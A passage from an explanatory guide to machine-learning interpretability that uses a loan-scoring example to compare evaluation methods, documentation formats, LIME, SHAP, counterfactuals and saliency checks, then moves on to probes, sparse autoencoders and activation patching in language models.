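| Executors | Senior staff who decide how scores become decisions | Whether those decisions are good ones |
| Decision-subjects | Applicants | Why the lender refused them, and how to change or challenge the result |
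| Data-subjects | Past borrowers whose records trained the model | How their data affects other people, and what deleting it would change |
| Examiners | Regulators, ombudsmen and auditors | What the system did in past cases, and what it would do in new ones |

One person can have several roles, and roles can conflict. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender may worry that applicants will game the model. Tomsett and colleagues point out that, to meet examiners' needs, the lender's system must either store each decision with its explanation or be able to generate the same explanation again later. A lender that retrains its model every month would therefore have to keep the explanations or the old versions of the model.

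The kind of explanation needed also depends on whether the system is in development or in use. In *Interpretability requirements*, part of the University of York's guidance on safety-critical systems, Ward notes that developers mostly need a general account of the model, which can reveal gaps in the data or flaws in the model's logic. Once the system is in use, people more often need explanations of individual decisions, for instance after an accident.

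### How can success be measured?

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation by whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their real work. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation* gives the example of radiologists testing software that marks fractures in X-rays. The evaluator measures the result of the work, such as how many errors the experts catch, and ideally compares it with how well they do when a person writes the explanations. This method gives the strongest evidence, but experts' time makes it expensive.

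In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified version of the task. In forward simulation, for example, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different one. Given the points formula and the applicant from South with a score of 380, a participant who understands the formula should predict a refusal and be able to say that repaying €2,500 of debt would reverse it.

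Functionally grounded evaluation uses a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs, instead of experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once such experiments have shown that the proxies work, but they also accept proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. A requirement such as "The model shall use at most twelve inputs" is easy to check, but SCHUFA's new score has only twelve criteria and still drew complaints that its results made no sense.

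A requirement should name the level of evaluation, because developers may otherwise choose the least demanding one. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and identified only 128 that had tested their explanations on people. They searched titles and abstracts for particular phrases, so they must have missed some studies, but even ten times as many would be only 7% of the papers. Many of the tests they found were weak and only asked participants whether a method was explainable.

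Ward adds that an explanation must suit its audience and be faithful to the model. People may be satisfied with an explanation that misdescribes the model, so a satisfaction survey cannot replace a check of faithfulness.

### Checking the record instead of the reader

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no test participants. The method replaces interpretability with requirements about provenance, which a tester can check by looking at the saved record.

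They use "interpretability" to mean insight into the patterns in the data, and "explainability" to mean insight into the model, which is what "interpretability" more often means. Their usage is not entirely consistent, since they also want people to be able to simulate the model's behaviour.

Their first experiment uses linear regression with one input, which fits a straight line to the data. They break the interpretability requirement down in four steps:

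1. The development pipeline, meaning the programs that prepare the data and train the model, must provide interpretations of predictions for the user.
2. To make this possible, everything produced during development must be traceable.
3. To make it traceable, the pipeline must save its provenance.
4. The saved provenance must include the training data, the test data, the preprocessing steps and the equation of the fitted line.

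The last step contains four requirements, for a total of seven. These four are functional, and a tester can open the record and check whether each item is there. Vonderhaar and colleagues reason that if the items are there, the system meets the provenance requirement and therefore the interpretability requirement.

To test this, they used a software tool to save the provenance of a public linear regression example, then repeated the recorded steps in Microsoft Excel. They removed the empty data points, put the input on a standard scale and calculated the line, which matched the original. An auditor could do something similar with the lender's 10,000 records to check whether they produce the same points formula.

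The second experiment uses a model that predicts whether someone has a high income from inputs such as age, education and weekly working hours. Vonderhaar and colleagues could not simulate this model directly, so they used counterfactual explanations, which state what changes to the inputs would produce a different prediction. This experiment has eight requirements. The pipeline must save the list of selected inputs and the counterfactuals, but it no longer has to save an equation. The counterfactuals are meant to help people map which inputs lead to which prediction. However, the requirements don't specify how many counterfactuals are enough for a reliable map. They also don't explicitly include the trained model, which an examiner would need in order to check that the counterfactuals are true.

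A complete record doesn't show that anyone understands the model. The lender could save the same items for a neural network with a million weights. A tester could confirm that every item was there, and a developer could perhaps retrain the network from them, but neither would know why it refused a particular applicant. The regression was easy to understand because it was a straight line, not because its history was on file. The researchers also reproduced it themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a user could interpret a prediction, which is the subject of the top-level requirement.

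The first experiment checks that the record is good enough to rebuild the model. Suppose the lender's developers had deleted every borrower with a missing income and not written this down. An auditor who refitted the formula would probably get different points, and would know that something was missing from the record. This check is useful because examiners depend on documentation, but it does not test interpretability in the usual sense.

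### Model cards and datasheets

Developers already have standard formats for some of this documentation. A model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, is a one- or two-page description of a trained model. It has nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
- factors that may affect performance, such as demographic groups or equipment
- metrics
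- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The quantitative analyses report results for separate groups and for combinations of groups. The combinations matter because a loan model could be accurate for young applicants overall and for applicants from the South overall, yet often wrong about young applicants from the South. The section on training data can be brief, since Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers cannot always share the details.

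*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) suggests a fuller account of the data, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. It covers why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and what it is suitable for.

In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) studied whether engineers could turn model cards and datasheets into requirements. They judged that, on average, 83% of the sentences in ten model cards and 88% of those in ten datasheets contained relevant information. They then tried to rewrite these sentences in three established formats. EARS, which has a few fixed sentence patterns built around the word "shall", captured between 37% and 79% of the relevant information, depending on the document. Rupp's template, which also allows "should" and "may", captured between 41% and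 80%. Volere, which has extra fields for things like dependencies and open issues, captured all of it, but much of it was recorded as background rather than as requirements.

EARS and Rupp's template handled known limitations badly, such as the fact that Llama 2's developers had tested it only in English. Such limitations are among the most important facts for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model. The documents were also repetitive and mixed general aims with minor technical details. Peng and colleagues looked for good examples, so typical documents are probably worse.

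A more basic problem with deriving requirements from a model card is that the card describes a model that already exists. In one case, researchers turned a description of a model with 1.3 billion parameters into the requirement that it "shall be" a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which the original model is bound to meet. Such a requirement can help a company check a replacement, but it cannot show whether the original was good enough for the people who rely on it.

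### Five requirements for the loan model

Suppose the lender wants to replace its points formula with boosted trees that use a hundred inputs, and the draft specification says "the model shall be interpretable to all stakeholders". The lender could write five requirements instead of that sentence. The numbers in them are invented, and a real lender would set them according to how much harm a mistake could do.

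| For whom, and when | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before release | Developers shall be able to find misleading patterns that the model has learned | A tester alters the loan records in five different ways, for example so that self-employed borrowers never default, and trains a copy of the model on each version. Developers who don't know about the changes identify at least four |
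| Loan officers, before release | Officers shall be able to predict the model's decisions | At least 24 of 30 officers correctly predict 16 or more of 20 decisions |
| Loan officers, in use | Officers shall be able to spot data-entry errors from the information on their screens | A tester adds a zero to the debt in 20 of 200 files. Officers find at least 18 of these and wrongly flag no more than ten others |
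| Refused applicants, in the refusal letter | If a different postcode alone would have led to approval, the letter shall say so | A tester reruns 500 refused applications with the other postcode. Every letter that should mention the postcode does |
| Regulators, after a complaint | The lender shall be able to reproduce any decision from the past five years, with its original explanation | A regulator picks 100 past decisions. Every score and explanation matches the original |

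The test for data-entry errors is application-grounded, because officers do their real work with the real display. The postcode and reproduction tests can be run without judging whether anyone understands the model. A letter that mentions the debt but leaves out a decisive postcode fails the postcode test.

The prediction test needs the most careful design. Each officer first studies some past applications, with the model's decisions and explanations. The officer then sees 20 new applications without the decisions, scores or explanations, because any of these could give away the answer. If half of the 20 are refusals, an officer who guesses has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. But experienced officers may predict well simply because they know which applicants usually repay. The lender should give a second group the same past applications and decisions, but without the explanations.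 If both groups do equally well, the explanations haven't helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, running its prediction test in two phases to see whether people do better after reading explanations.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the lender should count the officers who pass and not just average their scores. In its experiment, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify line graphs, using highlighting that showed which part of each graph the AI had supposedly used. The 51 people who saw fully correct highlighting were right 69% of the time on average, but 23 of them were right at least 80% of the time, while many of the others did little better than chance.

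Asking officers whether they understand the model would be a poor substitute for the test. When only 55% of the highlighted area was correct, participants' accuracy fell to about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Good predictions don't prove understanding. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could describe the rule correctly, although some of the others may have struggled to put it into words. The lender should therefore include unusual cases in the test, such as well-paid applicants from South, because officers who have misunderstood the rule are likely to get these wrong. It could also ask officers which inputs mattered most.

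Using a language model in place of the 30 officers could save the lender money. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such models can bypass the explanations, in which case their success would be little evidence of whether the explanations help people.

The pass mark of 24 out of 30 is much higher than the success rate in Baer and colleagues' experiment, but they chose abstract graphs so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. To find a realistic pass mark, the lender could first try the test on its points formula. If officers can predict the formula's decisions but not those of the boosted trees, the lender can look for better explanations, accept a lower pass mark or keep the formula.

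## How do tools for explaining predictions work, and where do they fail?

If a lender's loan officers can't predict what its boosted trees will do, the lender could replace the trees with a model that people can read, such as a generalised additive model. Or it could keep the trees and use a separate method to produce post-hoc explanations. Three well-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which score each input's contribution to an output.

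### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve for each input:

score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(postcode)

A GAM that predicts a probability converts the sum of its curves into that probability at the end, as logistic regression does with its own sum. The lender's points formula is a GAM whose income and debt curves are straight lines. In other GAMs, training can bend the curves to fit the data. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) lists GAMs among the glass-box models, along with decision trees and simple point systems. The "sum of curves" in the pneumonia study was a GAM with extra terms for pairs of inputs.

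Suppose training produces this debt curve (the numbers are invented):

| Debt | €0 | €10,000 | €20,000 | €30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | +40 | +20 | −30 | −35 |

The height of the curve shows how many points a given debt adds to or subtracts from the score, so the difference between two heights shows the effect of changing the debt. Going from €10,000 to €20,000 of debt lowers the score by 50 points, whatever the applicant's income or postcode. An odd shape can also reveal a fault. If the curve rose again above €60,000, a developer should check how many borrowers owed that much. If there were only four, and all of them happened to repay, the developer could flatten that part of the curve by hand.

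A GAM with only single-input curves can't represent that debt matters less at high incomes. Adding a term for income and debt together solves this, but to find the effect of borrowing more, the developer must then read a surface as well as the debt curve. Related inputs also make the curves harder to interpret. If the model also includes monthly loan repayments, which rise with debt, training may divide the effect of debt between the two curves almost arbitrarily, so that neither shows all of it.

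### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only black-box access. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it on the principle that a simple model may describe a complicated one well enough near a single case. To explain one applicant's score, LIME does the following:

1. It invents several thousand applicants by randomly altering the real one.
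2. It runs the lender's model on each of them.
3. It gives each invented applicant a weight, which is larger the more they resemble the real one.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the results, so that errors on the closest applicants count most.

The coefficients of this weighted sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the lender's model, π is the weighting by closeness, L measures how badly g matches f under that weighting, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a ban on using more than ten inputs.

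Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the posts' headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model would probably have failed on text from other sources.

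LIME's explanation depends on how close to the real applicant an invented one must be to carry much weight. Suppose the lender's tree-based model adds 15 points once income passes €45,000, and an applicant earns €40,000. If nearly all the weight falls on invented applicants within €2,000 of that income, LIME gives income a coefficient near zero. With a wider neighbourhood, the coefficient is clearly positive. Both coefficients describe the model correctly over their own range of incomes, but only the second shows the applicant that a €6,000 raise would increase the score.

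Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the applicant, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the invented cases and reporting the result to the user. They also thought LIME was fairly robust to randomness in its sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

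### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, a change to the inputs that would reverse the decision, a program searches for the applicant x′ who is most similar to the real applicant x and whom the model would approve:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ 400

Under the points formula, the refused applicant from South needs €4,000 more income or €2,500 less debt. The debt change is smaller in euros. But if incomes typically vary by €20,000 and debts by €5,000, the income change is 0.2 of the typical variation and the debt change is 0.5, so a program that measures distance relative to typical variation would report the income change. Some tools generate several different counterfactuals instead of choosing one, including DiCE, which Vonderhaar and colleagues used in their second experiment.

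Counterfactuals resemble the way people explain things. Philosophers and psychologists whose work Alvarez-Melis and colleagues surveyed often argue that people explain why one thing happened instead of another, which a list of scores for the actual outcome doesn't do.

A counterfactual is also easy to verify, because anyone with access to the model can run the changed application. But it describes only one change and doesn't show how much each input contributed to the score. The change may be impossible, such as becoming younger, or it may be bad advice. For example, a search through boosted trees might find that another €300 of debt leads to approval, because it would move the applicant across a threshold that the trees learned from a handful of records. The developer should investigate this result, and the applicant should not borrow more because of it.

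### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the members and divides among them the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

Suppose the lender's boosted trees use only income, debt and postcode and give a score out of 100. An applicant from North scores 70, while the average is 40. To find out what each input contributed, SHAP needs the score the model would give from only some of the inputs. Because the trees require all three, SHAP fills in each missing input with values from a set of past borrowers, called the background, and averages the resulting scores.

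| Known inputs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Income | 60 |
| Debt | 45 |
| Postcode | 50 |
| Income and debt | 68 |
| Income and postcode | 62 |
| Debt and postcode | 55 |
| All three | 70 |

Learning the postcode raises the score by 10 points if nothing else is known, from 40 to 50. It raises the score by only 2 if income and debt are already known, from 68 to 70. Neither order is more correct than the other, so Shapley's formula averages over all of them:

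φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the average score when the model knows the set of inputs S. The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one input and 1/3 when it contains two. This gives:

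- **Income:** 1/3 × 20 + 1/6 × 23 + 1/6 × 12 + 1/3 × 15 = 17.5
- **Debt:** 1/3 × 5 + 1/6 × 8 + 1/6 × 5 + 1/3 × 8 = 6.5
- **Postcode:** 1/3 × 10 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 10 + 1/3 × 2 = 6.0

The attributions add up to 30, the difference between 70 and 40. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley's formula is the only way to divide the total that has this property and two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent input gets no credit. Consistency means that an input's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every situation. LIME's usual weighting breaks local accuracy, consistency or both, but Lundberg and Lee found a different weighting that makes LIME's procedure produce Shapley values, and they called the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

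Three inputs give only eight sets to try, but a hundred would give more than 10³⁰, so Kernel SHAP tries a sample of them.

### What a SHAP score leaves out

If half of the background borrowers live in South, the 68 in the table is the average of 70, the applicant's real score, and 66, the score the same applicant would get in South. Moving to South would therefore lower the applicant's score by 4 points, not by the 6 points that the applicant might infer from the 6.0 for postcode. The same move would lower the background borrowers' scores by 20 points on average, because they average 50 when SHAP places them all in North and therefore 30 when it places them all in South. The 6.0 combines these two cases and doesn't measure the effect of the move in either.

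An attribution also doesn't show what causes repayment. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that people rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often. If a developer applied SHAP to the pneumonia networks, a negative score for asthma could describe the network correctly even though the medical conclusion was wrong.

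The scores also depend on the baseline, the group with which SHAP compares the applicant. For a weighted sum, if SHAP treats the inputs as independent, the attribution is simply

φᵢ = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

The US refusal notice is based on this calculation. Income was either a strength of the refused applicant from South or the main reason for the refusal, depending on the comparison group. A lender that uses SHAP to write such notices chooses the comparison group when it picks the background data, perhaps without noticing.

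Finally, the scores depend on how SHAP fills in unknown inputs. The usual method combines the applicant's known values with values from random background borrowers, as if the inputs were independent. It may pair an income of €12,000 with a debt of €300,000, and the model's output for such an applicant may be meaningless. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP instead uses only values that plausibly go with the known ones, but their practical methods mostly assume independence because it is easier to calculate.

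SHAP's two ways of filling in unknown inputs can give very different answers when inputs are related. Suppose a model uses income but not tax paid, which rises in exact step with income. Knowing an applicant's income raises the score from 40 to 60. If SHAP fills in the unknowns independently, income gets 20 points and tax gets none. If it fills in values that are plausible given the known inputs, each gets 10, because knowing the tax reveals the income. The first method is better for a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses. The second may suit an auditor who suspects that one input is a proxy for another, but it gives credit to an input the model doesn't use.

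Independent filling doesn't prevent all sharing of credit. If training had split the weight equally between income and tax, each would get 10 points under either method. Debt, worth 12, would then rank first, even though the applicant's income level was worth 20.

*RelShap* (2026) partly fixes SHAP for data from relational databases by restricting it to combinations that the database's structure and contents allow. In controlled tests where the right answer was known, it identified the most important input, while three other versions of SHAP did not.

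### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

A saliency map is a feature attribution that scores each pixel of an image, usually shown as a heat map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps reflect what a network has learned.

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Another trained a new network on the training images with their labels shuffled, until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

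Plain gradients, calculated for each pixel, passed the test. So did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, one of the layers that detect visual patterns. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights became random. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained model. Someone who saw a sharp outline of a bird could easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

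Later work weakened the case for using these tests to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure random noise score very well, because two unrelated patterns of noise look nothing like each other. They also found that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Their own test blurred the regions each method scored highest and measured how much the network's prediction changed. Guided Backpropagation did better on this test than several methods that had beaten it on randomisation.

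This criticism doesn't undermine the principle behind the original tests, since an explanation that never changes when the model does can't explain the model. Failing such a test is a reason to investigate a method, but passing is weak evidence that the method is faithful.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Methods counted as disagreeing when they named different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

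The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets of tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news text, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. Random noise was probably not the main cause of these differences, because the researchers gave the sampling methods enough samples for the explanations to settle. Agreement was much better for images when LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole patches instead of pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

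The two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the points formula, another €1,000 of debt always subtracts 8 points, so a gradient gives debt a value of −8. If the refused applicant and the average applicant both owe €10,000, SHAP gives debt a value of 0. The gradient measures how a change in debt would affect the applicant's points, while SHAP measures how far the applicant's debt moves their points from the average. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider it usually a mistake to ask which of two methods is correct without specifying what the explanation should measure.

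*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree on an explanation that doesn't help with the developer's task.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate curves, each input's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

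Suppose the lender scores people on income alone, and an applicant scores 70 when the average is 40. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 30, whether earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The attribution therefore gives no information about which would happen.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a developer uses the attribution to decide between two possibilities, such as whether more income raises or lowers the score. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for any rule the developer might use,

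specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the rule's worst-case rate of being right when the first possibility is true, and sensitivity is its worst-case rate of being right when the second is true. A coin flip has 0.5 for both, and no rule can beat guessing across all the models the theorem covers. The proof keeps a model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it further away until the attribution equals any chosen number.

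This is a worst-case result for flexible models, such as moderately large neural networks. It doesn't apply if the developer knows the model is a weighted sum, and it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used each method's explanations to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The experiments didn't include boosted trees.

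Their remedy is to query the model directly. In one example with ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of the cases where the output is sensitive to small changes, with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The output of boosted trees does change abruptly, but a developer with white-box access can work around this by listing every debt level at which any tree splits, then running the applicant's data with one debt value from each interval between splits. The results show exactly how the model's output varies with that applicant's debt.

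### What newer work has found

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly added to these concerns. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and the same people with different random samples of 100 background records. For one neural network trained on a public credit dataset, the input ranked most important differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A lender that had to name its main reason for refusing someone could therefore give a different reason if it reran SHAP.

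The problem was less severe with the same kind of network on a smaller German credit dataset, where the top input kept its place in about 96% of runs. A better way of choosing background records reduced the 42.9% to 32.0%. Replacing the records with a few typical profiles made reruns far more consistent, but on the first credit dataset the top three inputs then often differed from those SHAP found with the full training data. A stable explanation can therefore differ from the one the developer intended to calculate.

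Data preparation can also change an explanation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped ages into bands before running SHAP but left the model unchanged. For one person in a US census dataset, age fell from the most important input to the fifth.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeated this kind of experiment with a control. Patel first ran SHAP and LIME several times without changing anything, to measure how much their scores vary by chance, and then grouped ages in six different ways. SHAP's score for age changed by more than the chance variation in all six cases, and LIME's in only two. However, LIME's scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between reruns, which makes real changes harder to detect.

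Patel found that the ranking of inputs barely changed for most people, so the earlier finding of a fall from first place to fifth may be unusual. Patel also proved that, for Kernel SHAP, grouping ages is equivalent to rounding the person's age and the ages in the background data, then explaining the original model. Part of the change therefore comes from explaining a different input, which isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP.

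None of these improvements removes the limit that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Better sampling brings SHAP's estimates closer to the exact Shapley values, but the theorem applies to the exact values too.

### What each tool can support

| Tool | What it can support | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | Exact statements about how each input affects the score, and a search for suspicious patterns | Compare its accuracy with the complex model's. Ask someone who knows the field to read every curve, and count the records behind any odd part |
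| LIME | A rough account of the model near one case, and leads for debugging | Rerun it with new random samples and wider and narrower neighbourhoods. Test the fitted sum on fresh cases nearby |
| Counterfactual explanation | A statement that a specific change would reverse a decision | Run the changed case through the model in use, and confirm that the person could make the change |
| SHAP | A division of the difference between one score and a stated baseline | Record the baseline and how SHAP filled in unknown inputs. Rerun it with other background samples, then change the top inputs and rerun the model |
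| Saliency map | A suggestion of which parts of an image to examine | Randomise the model's weights to see whether the map changes, then cover the highlighted areas to see whether the prediction changes |

If the lender uses SHAP to rank the reasons for a refusal, it should choose the comparison group before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the most convenient reason. It should also run SHAP several times on the same refusals. If the top two reasons keep switching order, the lender should use more records from the comparison group, and if that doesn't help, it should report both reasons.

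## What can developers learn from looking inside a language model?

SHAP divides one number, such as a credit score, among a model's inputs. A language model writes text, so there is no single number to divide. Suppose the lender uses a language model to summarise applicants' letters for its loan officers. The summary of a letter from South includes "unstable income", although the applicant never mentioned it, and a developer wants to know why.

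A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and a feature attribution method can explain any one of these probabilities. The tokens the model has already written also count as inputs, so explaining each token in a 100-token summary of a 400-token letter would give the developer 400 + 401 + … + 499 = 44,950 scores.

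Even a developer who read all the scores would learn little. The scores for "unstable" concern the choice of that word over others, including "irregular", which would have misled the officer just as much. The word "income" might be attributed mostly to "unstable", the word just before it. The summary may also depend on an intermediate conclusion, such as that the applicant does seasonal work, which can't receive a score because it isn't an input. Attributions are more useful if the developer can reduce the question to one number, such as the probability that the next word is "approve", but they then have the same limits as attributions for other models.

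### Activations

A language model's intermediate conclusions have to be somewhere in its calculations. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists, called activations, through a series of layers that each change them. The activations differ with each input, while the model's weights stay the same.

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. A 400-token letter therefore produces about 59 million numbers, hardly any of which mean anything to a reader. Researchers have several methods for interpreting them, all of which need white-box access to the model.

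### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects one kind of information in activations. Suppose the developer suspects that the model works out which district an applicant lives in. The developer takes 2,000 letters, deletes the addresses, runs the model on each letter and saves the activation h at the last token of a middle layer. Then the developer fits a logistic regression to 1,500 of them:

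probability of South = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the activation's values, and b is a constant. If the probe is correct for 90% of the other 500 letters, the activations contain information about the district, which might come from mentions of the closed factory.

Probes take little compute to run, but someone has to label the examples they are trained on. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether developers could avoid labelling by using a model's neurons, the individual units inside its layers, as detectors. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

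### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its developer thought to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find out what else an activation contains. The usual explanation for why single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so the concepts overlap. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how a sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary, which it learns in training:

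minimise ‖h − Σ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

Each d is an entry in the dictionary, called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in this activation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty.

The formula does not reward features for being understandable to people. A person or another language model has to label each feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label may predict when a feature is active but describe only something that tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to. For example, a feature labelled "seasonal work" might respond to any mention of summer.

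*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether such features control GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In each of 512 prompts, the researchers tried to change which of two verbs the model preferred by copying the strengths of five features from another prompt. This never worked with a standard sparse autoencoder, so the chosen features did no better than random ones. It worked in about 9% and 7% of cases with two modified versions. The choice of verb may depend on more than five features, but a developer who assumed that these five controlled it would have been wrong.

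Simpler methods sometimes match or outperform more complex ones. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, particularly when the requests differed from the training examples. Shone and Dunlap found that steering a model's behaviour through single neurons could work about as well as methods that need training.

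### Tracing a computation

Features show what an activation contains at one point in the model. To follow a calculation from one point to the next, researchers first train a replacement model that imitates the original but has components people can inspect. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.

Šekrst and Geld describe how Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph of the model's computation showed that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". This suggested that the model identified the state first and then its capital, instead of linking Dallas directly to Austin.

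The graph alone could not establish this, because it describes the replacement model. So the researchers suppressed the Texas feature in the original model and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". Each prompt needs its own graph, which takes a lot of human work, so developers can use this method for a few important cases but not for every letter the lender receives.

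### Interventions, and the difference between correlation and cause

Replacing Texas with California is an intervention, in which the researcher changes an activation and observes the effect on the output. Interventions matter because the other methods mostly find correlations. For example, the developer's probe could identify the district correctly 90% of the time even if the model never used that information in a summary.

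One common intervention is activation patching, which *Behemoth* (2026) describes. The lender's developer could use it as follows:

1. Run the model on the letter from South and record the summary.
2. Run it on a copy that differs only in having an address in North, and save the activations.
3. Run the first letter again, but at one layer and token, replace the activation with the saved one.
4. Check whether "unstable income" disappears, then repeat for other layers, tokens and letters.

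Suppose patching the address removes the phrase from the summaries of 30 of 50 letters, while equally large random changes remove it from only two. Information about the address then affects the summary. If patching also removes the phrase from only two, the district probably has no effect at that point, although it could still have one elsewhere in the model.

A successful intervention may not show where best to correct a model. *Behemoth* used patching to find which parts of a model trained on synthetic facts mattered most for recalling them. The results matched where one editing method, ROME, worked best. They were a poorer guide to where to fine-tune, because fine-tuning the last layers best preserved the model's accuracy.

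Changing an activation can show that it affects a model's output, but doesn't prove what the activation represents. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, researchers changed an activation that seemed to represent a model's belief about which numbers would earn a reward, and the model's choices changed. The choices could also have changed if the activation represented the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers.

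### Translating activations into text

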